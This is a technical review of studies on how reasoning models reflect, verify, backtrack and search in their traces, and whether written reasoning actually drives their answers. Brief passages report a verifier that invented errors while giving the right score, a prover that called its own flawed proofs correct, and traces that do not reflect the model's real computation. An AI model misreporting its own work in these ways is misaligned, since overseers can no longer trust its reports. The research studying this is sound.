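In ordinary traces, a model often states an answer and then keeps reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this later reasoning in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked the answer proposals, and human readers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample.

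Over 90% of the passages between one proposed answer and the next left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where reflection was less necessary.

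Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They gave three models, each with 32 billion parameters, three newer tests and two older ones, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Average proposals per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 10.2 |
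| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 87.6% | 5.7 |

At most 16% of the traces could therefore contain a correction after the first proposed answer, and in some of those the model must have replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues kept only traces that finished within the length limit, so the figures exclude cases where the model reached the limit before settling on an answer.

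Neither result covers checks made before the first complete answer. A model may have corrected several mistakes by then, and those corrections count towards the first answer's accuracy. Long and colleagues also studied these earlier checks, using GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four models. In many cases, about a third of the steps were reflective. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed an earlier result.

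That still leaves a fair number of corrections. If each check has a one-in-ten chance of finding an error, ten independent checks in a trace have a 65% chance of finding at least one. The share of useful checks also depends on how researchers collect them. When Long and colleagues gathered 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems for a later experiment, GPT-5 labeled about 30% as having found or corrected an error.

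Traces full of confirming checks can nevertheless be good training data. Kang and colleagues took traces with at least six correct proposals and made six training sets by cutting the traces off after the first proposal, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two models on each set, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longest traces gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest, even though the set with the longest traces covered only half as many problems.

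Almost all of this gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections exposed the models to several ways of solving the same problem. Models trained only on traces in which a wrong answer was later fixed were about as accurate as models trained on no such traces, and no better at fixing their own answers.

Kang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

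### What makes a model stop or check again

If the answer rarely changes, something else must determine when a model stops proposing it. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the model's internal confidence does. After each proposed answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded which digits the model gave high probability. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity at low-confidence answers from its average at high-confidence ones. The difference is a direction in which the model's activity can be pushed.

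Pushing the model towards high confidence right after a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 22 to 34 percentage points. Pushing it towards low confidence raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When the push towards high confidence continued after a proposal in the middle of a trace, the remaining text was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained about four fewer proposals. A continued push towards low confidence added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case.

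In the problem about cousins, for example, Olmo 3 proposed 107 because it could find nothing better, then wrote "maybe the answer is smaller" and continued. When pushed toward confidence, it proposed 107 again and stopped. The answer was right, but the model had not shown that a smaller set was impossible. When the push began at the start of a trace, Olmo 3's accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, so doubt is evidently useful while the model is still looking for an approach.

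The experiment shows that this signal can change the decision to stop, but not that the signal normally controls that decision. The models' reported confidence was only weakly related to whether they stopped. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, the strength of the internal signal at a proposal did not correlate with stopping there, although it did correlate with the probability of a word such as "Wait". Models also sometimes stopped without sounding confident, remarking instead on how much time they had spent.

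A model often seems close to moving on when it begins a reflection that confirms its earlier work. Liu and colleagues found that the first word of these reflections tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When they blocked "wait" wherever its probability was low, the outputs of five models became 8% to 19% shorter with about the same accuracy.

### Confirming checks as insurance

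A check that usually finds nothing can still be worth doing, because it sometimes catches an error and because an answer that passes is more likely to be right. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and rejects 5% of correct ones (r = 0.05). Passing one check raises the chance to about 93%, and passing a second, independent check raises it to about 98%. If the second check only repeats the first, the chance stays at about 93%.

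Removing the checks tests this argument. Kang and colleagues did so by stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found its first answer. This cut token use by 30% but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the model gave a quarter more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a fairly easy test, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so errors more than doubled. The detector probably caused some of this loss by stopping the model too early, because the loss was larger than the gain from later reflections in any of the eight models in the main analysis.

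Long and colleagues tested a gentler intervention on three models. Whenever a model began to recheck a result, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. The model could still change its approach. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, and the traces became 11% to 13% shorter.

They then blocked a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar checks in their collection had found nothing. The traces were still 8% to 9% shorter. Two models scored about half a point higher than without any intervention, and the third scored 0.9 points lower. The half-point gains are too small to mean much, but the comparison suggests that a minority of checks provide most of the protection against errors, and that the results of similar past checks can help identify them.

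The insurance argument justifies checking in general, but it is much less convincing when a model proposes the same answer for the eighth time. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that models reflect most on easy problems, where mistakes are least likely.

### Training a model to check

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write long traces, but rewarding correct answers does not necessarily teach a model to correct its own reasoning.

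In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to solve problems with training it only to judge its own answers. In the judging-only training, the model solved problems, an automatic checker labeled its answers as correct or incorrect, and the model was rewarded for predicting the label. Half of the answers in each batch were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be right only half the time. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

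| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge became about as good at solving as models trained to solve, and they wrote shorter traces. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not teach a model to judge. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest model improved at judging almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging.

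*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) set out to reward a model for sound proofs. The team first trained a separate verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's. But it could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors, so the team trained another checker to judge whether the reported errors existed and justified the score.

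They also found that the model writing the proofs tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To change this, they had the model follow each proof with its own assessment and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close its score is to the verifier's and on whether the errors it describes are real. If the model follows the required format and describes errors accurately, the extreme cases earn these rewards:

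| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets more reward for admitting a fatal error than for denying it, but far more for fixing the error before finishing. This gives it a direct reason to check its work well, which a reward for the final answer alone does not.

After this training, the model could identify its better proofs. On problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, Shao and colleagues had it write 32 proofs of each, and the ones it rated highest were clearly better than average. Its proofs also improved when it could revise them. However, the verifier that graded these proofs was the same one the model had learned to agree with.

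Human experts graded the contest solutions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

These results required much more than one self-checking trace. An outside program kept a pool of 64 or more proofs for each problem, ran 64 checks on each proof, and had the model revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. If the checks were independent and each had just a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about once in 850 tries. But if each also had a 1% chance of rejecting a valid proof, almost half of the valid proofs would fail at least one check. This rule works only if false alarms are very rare, and it cannot catch a flaw that the verifier never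 detects.

Later models still have trouble rejecting bad proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts a rejection as correct only if the model's reasons and the error location it gives agree with an expert's. By this standard, the best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 55.8% of the invalid proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recognized more than 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 32.0% of the invalid ones.

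If DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the other 44.2% of invalid proofs and never rejected a valid one, one check would raise the probability that a proof is valid from 50% to only 69%. The real improvement is probably larger, because the strict standard also counts a rejection for the wrong reason as a failure. Across the models tested, scoring only the verdict raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

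## Backtracking: when a model abandons a line and where it returns

When a check fails or a line of reasoning stops making progress, the solver has to decide whether to abandon the line, how far back to go, and what to try from there. A search program makes these decisions by fixed rules, while a reasoning model makes them in prose and can get any of them wrong.

### Going back without erasing anything

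A search program restores an earlier state from memory, but a model can only add text. To go back, it has to write out the earlier state again or pick it out from among everything written since. Restating it uses tokens, but leaving it unstated risks errors. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10. More than a hundred steps into its trace, the model computed 6 ÷ (10 − 8) = 3 without noting that 4 was the only original number left. It then wrote 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. Its check flagged the missing 4 but not the repeated 8. In this game, invalid steps tended to come when the model had stopped listing the remaining numbers.

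The failed line also remains in the model's context, where it can help. If Bob must live in house 1 or house 2, a contradiction in the first case proves the second. A calculation from a failed line is still true and may be useful elsewhere.

However, a line is marked as closed only by the sentence that rejected it, and the model can overlook that sentence. In one logic puzzle, the model worked out that the person who likes cruises could not live in house 1. About 40 steps later, it listed house 1 as a possibility for that person and continued from there. When the model returned to a line it had rejected, it did so without comment in 84% of cases in the logic puzzles and 97% in the Game of 24. Most of these lines really were dead ends. Pyligent, the training system described earlier, avoids this problem by deleting failed branches from the context.

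### Turning a trace into a tree

Words like "wait" and "alternatively" suggest that a model is changing course, but they don't show what it is leaving or whether it should. To find out, researchers have to reconstruct the search. ARBOR does this in three stages:

1. A language model labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or rejecting one. It also puts the content in a standard form, so that two wordings of the same fact match.
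2. An ordinary program replays the operations and builds a tree of the states the trace has reached.
3. The program works out whether a correct solution is still reachable from each state, and compares every new step with the tree to find errors.

On a sample with carefully reviewed labels, the first stage was right at least 89% of the time.

One logic-puzzle trace shows why the tree is useful. At step 66, the model split the problem into two cases. At step 86, it left the second case, although that case could still have led to the solution. The next two steps restated what step 68 had derived. At step 112, the model correctly rejected the first case, so it was right to move on at step 113. A detector that looks for switching words flags steps 86 and 113 alike.

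Li and colleagues applied the method to 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The tasks were ZebraLogic (working out from clues who lives in which house), the Game of 24, and PlanBench (planning a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks). The table gives the number of errors per 100 steps.

| Error | ZebraLogic | Game of 24 | PlanBench | Traces with at least one |
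|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a result again | 2.65 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 59% |
| Deriving from a rejected hypothesis | 0.34 | 2.62 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Dropping a hypothesis that could still succeed | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 47% |
| Rejecting such a hypothesis for a false reason | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 30% |
| Deriving a result that the state does not permit | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74% |

Steps with any error the program detects made up only 5.7% of all tokens. But some errors waste many more tokens than the step they occur in, because they send the model elsewhere for a long time.

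This method needs tasks for which a program can compute whether a solution is still reachable. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, studied less structured tasks: competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. They turned 1,260 traces from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b) and two chat models into graphs. The nodes are sentences or parts of sentences, and each link has one of 14 labels, including one for backtracking from a plan to an alternative. A graph suits these traces better than a tree because one step can draw on several earlier ones. Human annotators agreed closely on a small set of traces, but language models labeled the rest and were noticeably less accurate at finding the links, so the counts are approximate.

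In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the incorrect steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one. A working search should produce this pattern, since most of its mistakes should lie on lines it abandons. Lee and colleagues also found 2,514 places where a model worked through assumptions as in depth-first search, and 161 proofs by contradiction.

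The graphs of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were much more alike than those of the two chat models, which come from the same two developers. On a scale where 0 means identical, the difference was 0.010 between the reasoning models and 0.083 between the chat models. Reasoning training may lead different models to search in similar ways, although similar training data could have the same effect.

### Leaving a good line too early

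The decision to give up a line depends on how many tokens the alternatives would take. Suppose the current line has a 20% chance of succeeding within 1,000 more tokens, and a fresh start has a 30% chance within 3,000. The model should try the current line first, even though the fresh start is more likely to succeed, because that order uses 1,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 3,400 tokens on average, while the reverse order uses 3,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 3,700. The best order starts with the line that has the highest chance of success per token.

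A model can only estimate these chances roughly. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics and science traces, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model commented on favorably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those it commented on negatively. The comments help distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, but a model that dropped every step it criticized would drop many correct ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argued that reasoning models often abandon a line of thought too soon, which they called underthinking. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and found that wrong answers on AIME 2024 contained 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more changes of approach. In one trace, the first approach would have worked, but the model left it after 411 tokens. It then wrote another 7,270 tokens across 24 more lines of thought before guessing.

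Hard problems lead to both more switching and more wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show that switching caused the errors. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other models judge whether each line of reasoning in a wrong answer could have led to the right answer. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one such line.

This figure is weaker than it looks, because false acceptances alone could produce one of this size. In a test of the method, the judging models approved about 18% of the lines that had ended in a wrong answer. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a trace with ten bad lines and no good ones would have an 87% chance of at least one approval.

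Wang and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each new line, they lowered the model's scores for words such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of choosing such a word about twentyfold. They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching words per trace before | Switching words per trace after |
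|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

The weakest model gained nearly six points, so it had been missing correct answers by abandoning lines too early. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words but gained only one point, which is too small a gain to mean much on a test with 30 problems. Telling DeepSeek-R1 in the prompt to complete every idea did not help either.

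Part of the reason may be that many switches are justified. In the traces that Li and colleagues examined, half of the steps with a switching word abandoned a line of reasoning that could no longer succeed. A general penalty discourages these switches as much as the harmful ones.

A model can abandon a line that would have led to the solution. Given 1, 7, 8 and 12 to make 24, Qwen3-8B considered 12 × 2 but tried to make the 2 from only the 1 and the 7, leaving out the 8. It found no way and moved on to 12 − 8 = 4. The solution was 12 × (8 − 7 + 1).

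In these puzzles, the model mostly lost time when it dropped a good line. It typically spent about a fifth of the trace on other lines before it returned or the trace ended. It returned to the good line in 71% of cases in the Game of 24, 43% in ZebraLogic and 22% in PlanBench. Among finished traces of the same length, those where the model dropped a good line were about as likely to end in a correct answer as the others.

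The model was less likely to return to a line it had explicitly rejected. Once it had declared a workable line impossible, it went back to that line in only 18% of cases in the Game of 24, 21% in ZebraLogic and 1.5% in PlanBench. It evidently treats "this fails" as more final than "let me try something else", which makes sense only if its rejections are reliable.

The true rate of early abandonment could be much lower than the table suggests. Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample of the steps flagged as underthinking and confirmed only 32% of them, compared with 78% of those flagged as unsupported deductions. Some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers, because the text of a trace often doesn't make clear whether a line was still workable.

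### Searching without a system

Models often go back only a short way. Lee and colleagues found that a model reexamined a step soon after writing it an average of 19.1 times per trace, and checked a complete answer 6.1 times. When reexamining a recent step led to an explicit correction, 84% of the corrected steps were right, compared with 64% of the originals.

When Qwen3-8B abandoned a workable line, how far it went back depended on the task. In the Game of 24, it restarted from the original numbers 66% of the time. In ZebraLogic, it moved to a case on a neighboring branch 60% of the time, and in PlanBench it most often tried a different next action. These choices suit the tasks. A typical trace in the Game of 24 goes no more than seven levels deep in its tree, so a restart discards little work. In ZebraLogic, where the depth is 23, a restart would mean repeating many deductions that are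 still valid.

Keeping track of what remains to be tried is hard for reasoning models. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that these models wander through the possibilities instead of covering them systematically. They describe invalid steps, redundant exploration and conclusions that the reasoning does not support, and report that models that seem competent on simple tasks perform much worse as tasks get more complex.

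A small gap in coverage is enough to produce such a drop. A solver that misses the right option at one fork in ten will still find a solution three forks deep 73% of the time, but will find one 30 forks deep only about 4% of the time.

Li and colleagues measured wandering in the reconstructed trees by counting how often a trace left a region that contained no solution and later went back into it. In the Game of 24, the median number of returns was 2 for traces that ended in a correct answer, 10 for those that ended in a wrong one, and 14 for those that reached the token limit.

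Across the three tasks, 78% of these returns were to a region that the model had never ruled out, and 87% began with a step that did not count as an error. Because the model had left the region earlier without establishing that it was a dead end, it was usually doing new work there rather than repeating itself, though none of that work could succeed. A systematic search would have finished exploring the region before leaving it or recorded what remained unexplored.

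Dead ends also used up much of the token budget. When the model made several attempts at the same puzzle, the attempts that ran out of tokens used about twice as many on dead ends as those that finished. In the Game of 24, the medians were 3,180 and 1,580 tokens. Some difference is inevitable, because an attempt that happens to find the answer early has less time to go wrong. Still, removing every step flagged as an error would have freed enough tokens for only 2% of the unfinished attempts to finish. The rest would also have required a better choice of where to search.

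Larger models do not necessarily avoid these failures. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less likely to continue from a rejected hypothesis but dropped workable hypotheses about as often.

Research published in 2026 still finds both early abandonment and wandering, but in open models released in 2025. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested the leading systems of 2026. Lee and colleagues expect other reasoning models to produce similar graphs because the three they studied were so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but it is about the overall structure of the traces, not how often models abandon lines early or wander.

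### One long trace or many short ones

A solver can also abandon the whole attempt and start again from scratch. In *Stream of Search*, the model trained on clean solutions had one try at each Countdown problem, while the model trained on searches could make many. Qin and colleagues compared the two kinds of model more fairly by giving both the same amount of computation.

One experiment compared small models trained from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for difficult nine-by-nine Sudoku puzzles. For each game, one model learned from records of depth-first searches and wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, succeeding if any of them was right. Separate attempts worked better in Countdown, but a single long trace worked better in Sudoku.

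In Countdown, poor training examples held back the model that wrote long traces. The depth-first program that produced them solved only 57% of the problems, and the model copied its order of search, including its detours. Making this model larger did not help, whereas the model trained on clean solutions kept improving with size. The clean-solution model found most of its answers within ten attempts, after far fewer failures than the search program. Qin and colleagues tried training on a mixture of 32 search strategies, which helped but did not close the gap.

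The search traces were also wordier than necessary. When the researchers left out the last step of each line, which the model could work out internally, it did about as well as the model that made separate attempts. One long trace also takes more computation than many short attempts with the same total length, because part of the computation grows with the square of a text's length. That part is about 16 times as large for one trace of 4,096 tokens as for 16 attempts of 256 tokens each.

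After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown problems, more than the program it had learned from. The other model improved to just over 40% on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further attempts solved few additional problems.

In Sudoku, the search program solved about 98% of the puzzles, so its records were much better examples. The tree is also far deeper, with about 60 cells to fill instead of three operations to choose. Qin and colleagues identify this depth as a main reason for the different outcome.

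Depth matters for the same reason frequent checks did in the earlier calculation. Suppose a maze has a series of forks with two exits each, and every wrong exit hits a wall after one step. A solver that guesses at each fork and starts over at each wall needs eight tries on average to get through three forks, and more than a million to get through 20. A solver that can step back and take the other exit gets through 20 forks in about 40 steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, that a long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones.

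However, the maze favors the long trace because every mistake is immediately obvious. If each wrong exit led to a large region that looked just like the right one, a wandering solver could spend its whole trace there, while a fresh attempt would have a new chance of avoiding it.

Reasoning models do seem to get lost in this way. When a model answers the same question several times, its shorter traces are more likely to be right. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest of several traces raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with choosing one at random. Choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024. Its average accuracy was 73.8%. Taking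 the most common answer from 16 traces gave 79.7%, and taking the answer from the shortest trace gave 83.2%.

Cutting traces short would not necessarily improve a model's results. A trace is often long because its first lines failed, and stopping it early would leave the model without an answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports several AIME problems on which accuracy rose with trace length to a peak and then fell. More searching finds more solutions up to that point, but most of the traces that continue past it have gone wrong.

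Separate attempts work best when the solution involves few decisions and the attempts really differ from one another. They also require a way to pick out the right answer, which is easy in Countdown and Sudoku but not for a proof. A majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

A long trace is worth generating when many decisions depend on one another and a failed line is quick to detect or rules something out. The model also has to keep accurate track of what it has tried, which Qwen3-8B often failed to do. Reasoning models can usually combine backtracking with parallel sampling, since each of the 16 traces from DeepSeek-R1 was already a search with its own backtracking. Running several such searches in parallel limits the damage when one of them gets stuck.

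## Whether the written search is what finds the answer

So far, this report has treated a sentence in the trace that rejects a line of reasoning as the decision to abandon it. But the model's internal activity may have determined that decision before the sentence appeared, or the sentence may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

### Three accounts of what the text does

A model produces each token in a forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed number of layers. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can perform before it has to write the token.

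On the working account, the model gets around this limit by writing out the steps that lead to the answer. On the commentary account, the search happens in the model's internal activity, and the text is a description of that search or a rationalization of an answer the model already has. On the form account, the text helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Extra tokens give the model more passes to compute, and a familiar layout may make a problem more like those seen in training.

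The accounts predict different results when researchers interfere with the text.

| Account | Cutting the trace short | Altering a step | Training on other problems' traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The answer changes unless the cut comes late | The answer follows the altered step | Accuracy drops to that of a model with no trace |
| Commentary | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | Accuracy is the same as with correct traces or none |
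| Form | The answer gets worse | Little changes if the layout is intact | Accuracy stays well above that of a model with no trace |

These predictions are rough. A model that checks its work may notice an altered step and repair it, so an unchanged answer can also indicate good self-verification. Each account may also hold for some tasks, or for some sentences within a trace.

### Cutting traces short

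Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used cuts to test whether RLVR makes a model depend on what it writes. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), stops a trace of T tokens after k tokens and records pₖ, the probability the model then gives to its eventual answer. It compares each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the whole trace:

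CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model's confidence in its answer is the same before the first word as after the last, CIR is zero. If pₖ stays at 0.1 for half the trace and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.18 with natural ones.

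Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the text is informative to a reader. A program deletes the stated answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then infers the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the two inferred answers agree. The measure is lenient because a trace can skip steps and still point to one answer.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had no earlier RLVR training, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems with automatic checkers. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17 tasks. CIR rose on Countdown, which is reassuring because many search experiments use that task.

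Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer immediately. The immediate answers were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but the model that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate on tasks where either measure had ended high. This comparison is more convincing than the cuts alone because it directly tests whether the model could do the tasks without a trace. However, it somewhat favored immediate answers because it left out tasks on which the model had scored zero before training.

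The researchers also tried a small amount of imitation training before RLVR on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been near zero, including rotating matrices and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They fine-tuned Qwen on explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy had levelled off at about 30% without the examples, but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Written steps could evidently help on these tasks, but RLVR alone had not trained the model to write useful ones. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies habits a model already has.

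The other remedy added CIR or SR to the reward. Both measures rose, but accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model can therefore come to depend on its written reasoning without solving more problems, so a high CIR does not prove that the problem required it.

### Changing what a trace says

Cutting a step from the trace removes its meaning along with its length and layout, so altering a step is a better way to distinguish the working account from the form account. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested two chemistry models whose traces sometimes contain invented claims about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Corrupting such a claim in the trace affected the answer less than corrupting the same information in the question.

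For these claims, the result suggests that the trace is commentary rather than what finds the answer. But the model could still read the correct information in the question, so it had little need for the copy in the trace. It would need the trace more for an intermediate result that appears nowhere else.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that a result depends on. They chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence that had a different meaning. A sentence counts as important if the two sets have different distributions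 of final answers.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the largest effects, and calculations had smaller ones. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations ranked highest. Both results can be right. A forced answer improves once the needed number is in the text, but an earlier plan may have made it nearly certain that the model would calculate that number.

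One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward 20, multiplying the five digits by four binary digits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The multiplication is easy, so success depends on whether some sentence in the reasoning turns the model's attention to the leading digit.

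This experiment is hard to reconcile with a strict commentary account. Both sets of continuations start from the same text, so the model's internal activity is identical up to that point, and only the randomly sampled tokens after it differ. If the final answers then differ, the sampled words caused the difference, and the model's earlier activity had not determined the answer.

The sample was small, though, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved only some of the time. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) reports a similar effect for single tokens in mathematical traces. Some failing traces recovered when the researchers removed one token at which the chance of success had dropped sharply. Experiments in which a base model uses a few tokens from a trained one also provide evidence about how much individual words can affect a solution.

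### Training on the wrong traces

The strongest evidence for the form account comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Lehnert and colleagues had found that models solve more mazes when they write out an A* search before giving the route. *Beyond Semantics* added a control that paired each training maze with its own correct route but the A* trace of a different maze. The group trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and used a program to check every step the models wrote.

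A model trained only on routes solved 10.0% of mazes without loops. Adding correct search traces to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding traces from other mazes raised it to 83.3%. On grids with randomly placed walls, models trained on mismatched traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for models trained on correct ones. The models trained on mismatched traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

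Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces fit the problem either. For the model trained on correct traces of the random grids, GRPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the reported validity of the model's traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

*Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than the text's meaning. In line with this, when Valmeekam and colleagues mismatched only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the mismatched share grew. They claim only that a trace can help without being meaningful, not that traces can never be meaningful.

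The most serious challenge to a general form account came in September 2026 from a team that again included Kambhampati. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used the school-style word problems from Ye and colleagues' experiments on learning from errors. The team trained 124-million-parameter models on problems needing at most 15 operations and varied only the traces. In some versions, they shuffled the words and symbols in the opening part of every trace.

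| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

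Here, traces from other problems were no better than no trace, and on the shorter problems they were slightly worse. The 81.7% in the first column is high only because it includes many easy problems. The model with mismatched traces correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On the longest problems it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which scores about 15%. The working account predicts this pattern for problems too long to solve internally.

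The shuffled traces complicate this, because a model can benefit from text that no reader could follow. Every trace with a shuffled opening was invalid by Puduppully and colleagues' standard, yet the model did as well with 10% of the sentences shuffled as with clean traces. But the shuffled block still contained the names and values from the original sentences, and the rest of the trace was intact, so the invalid text was not necessarily meaningless. Shuffling more of the trace steadily lowered accuracy on the longer problems.

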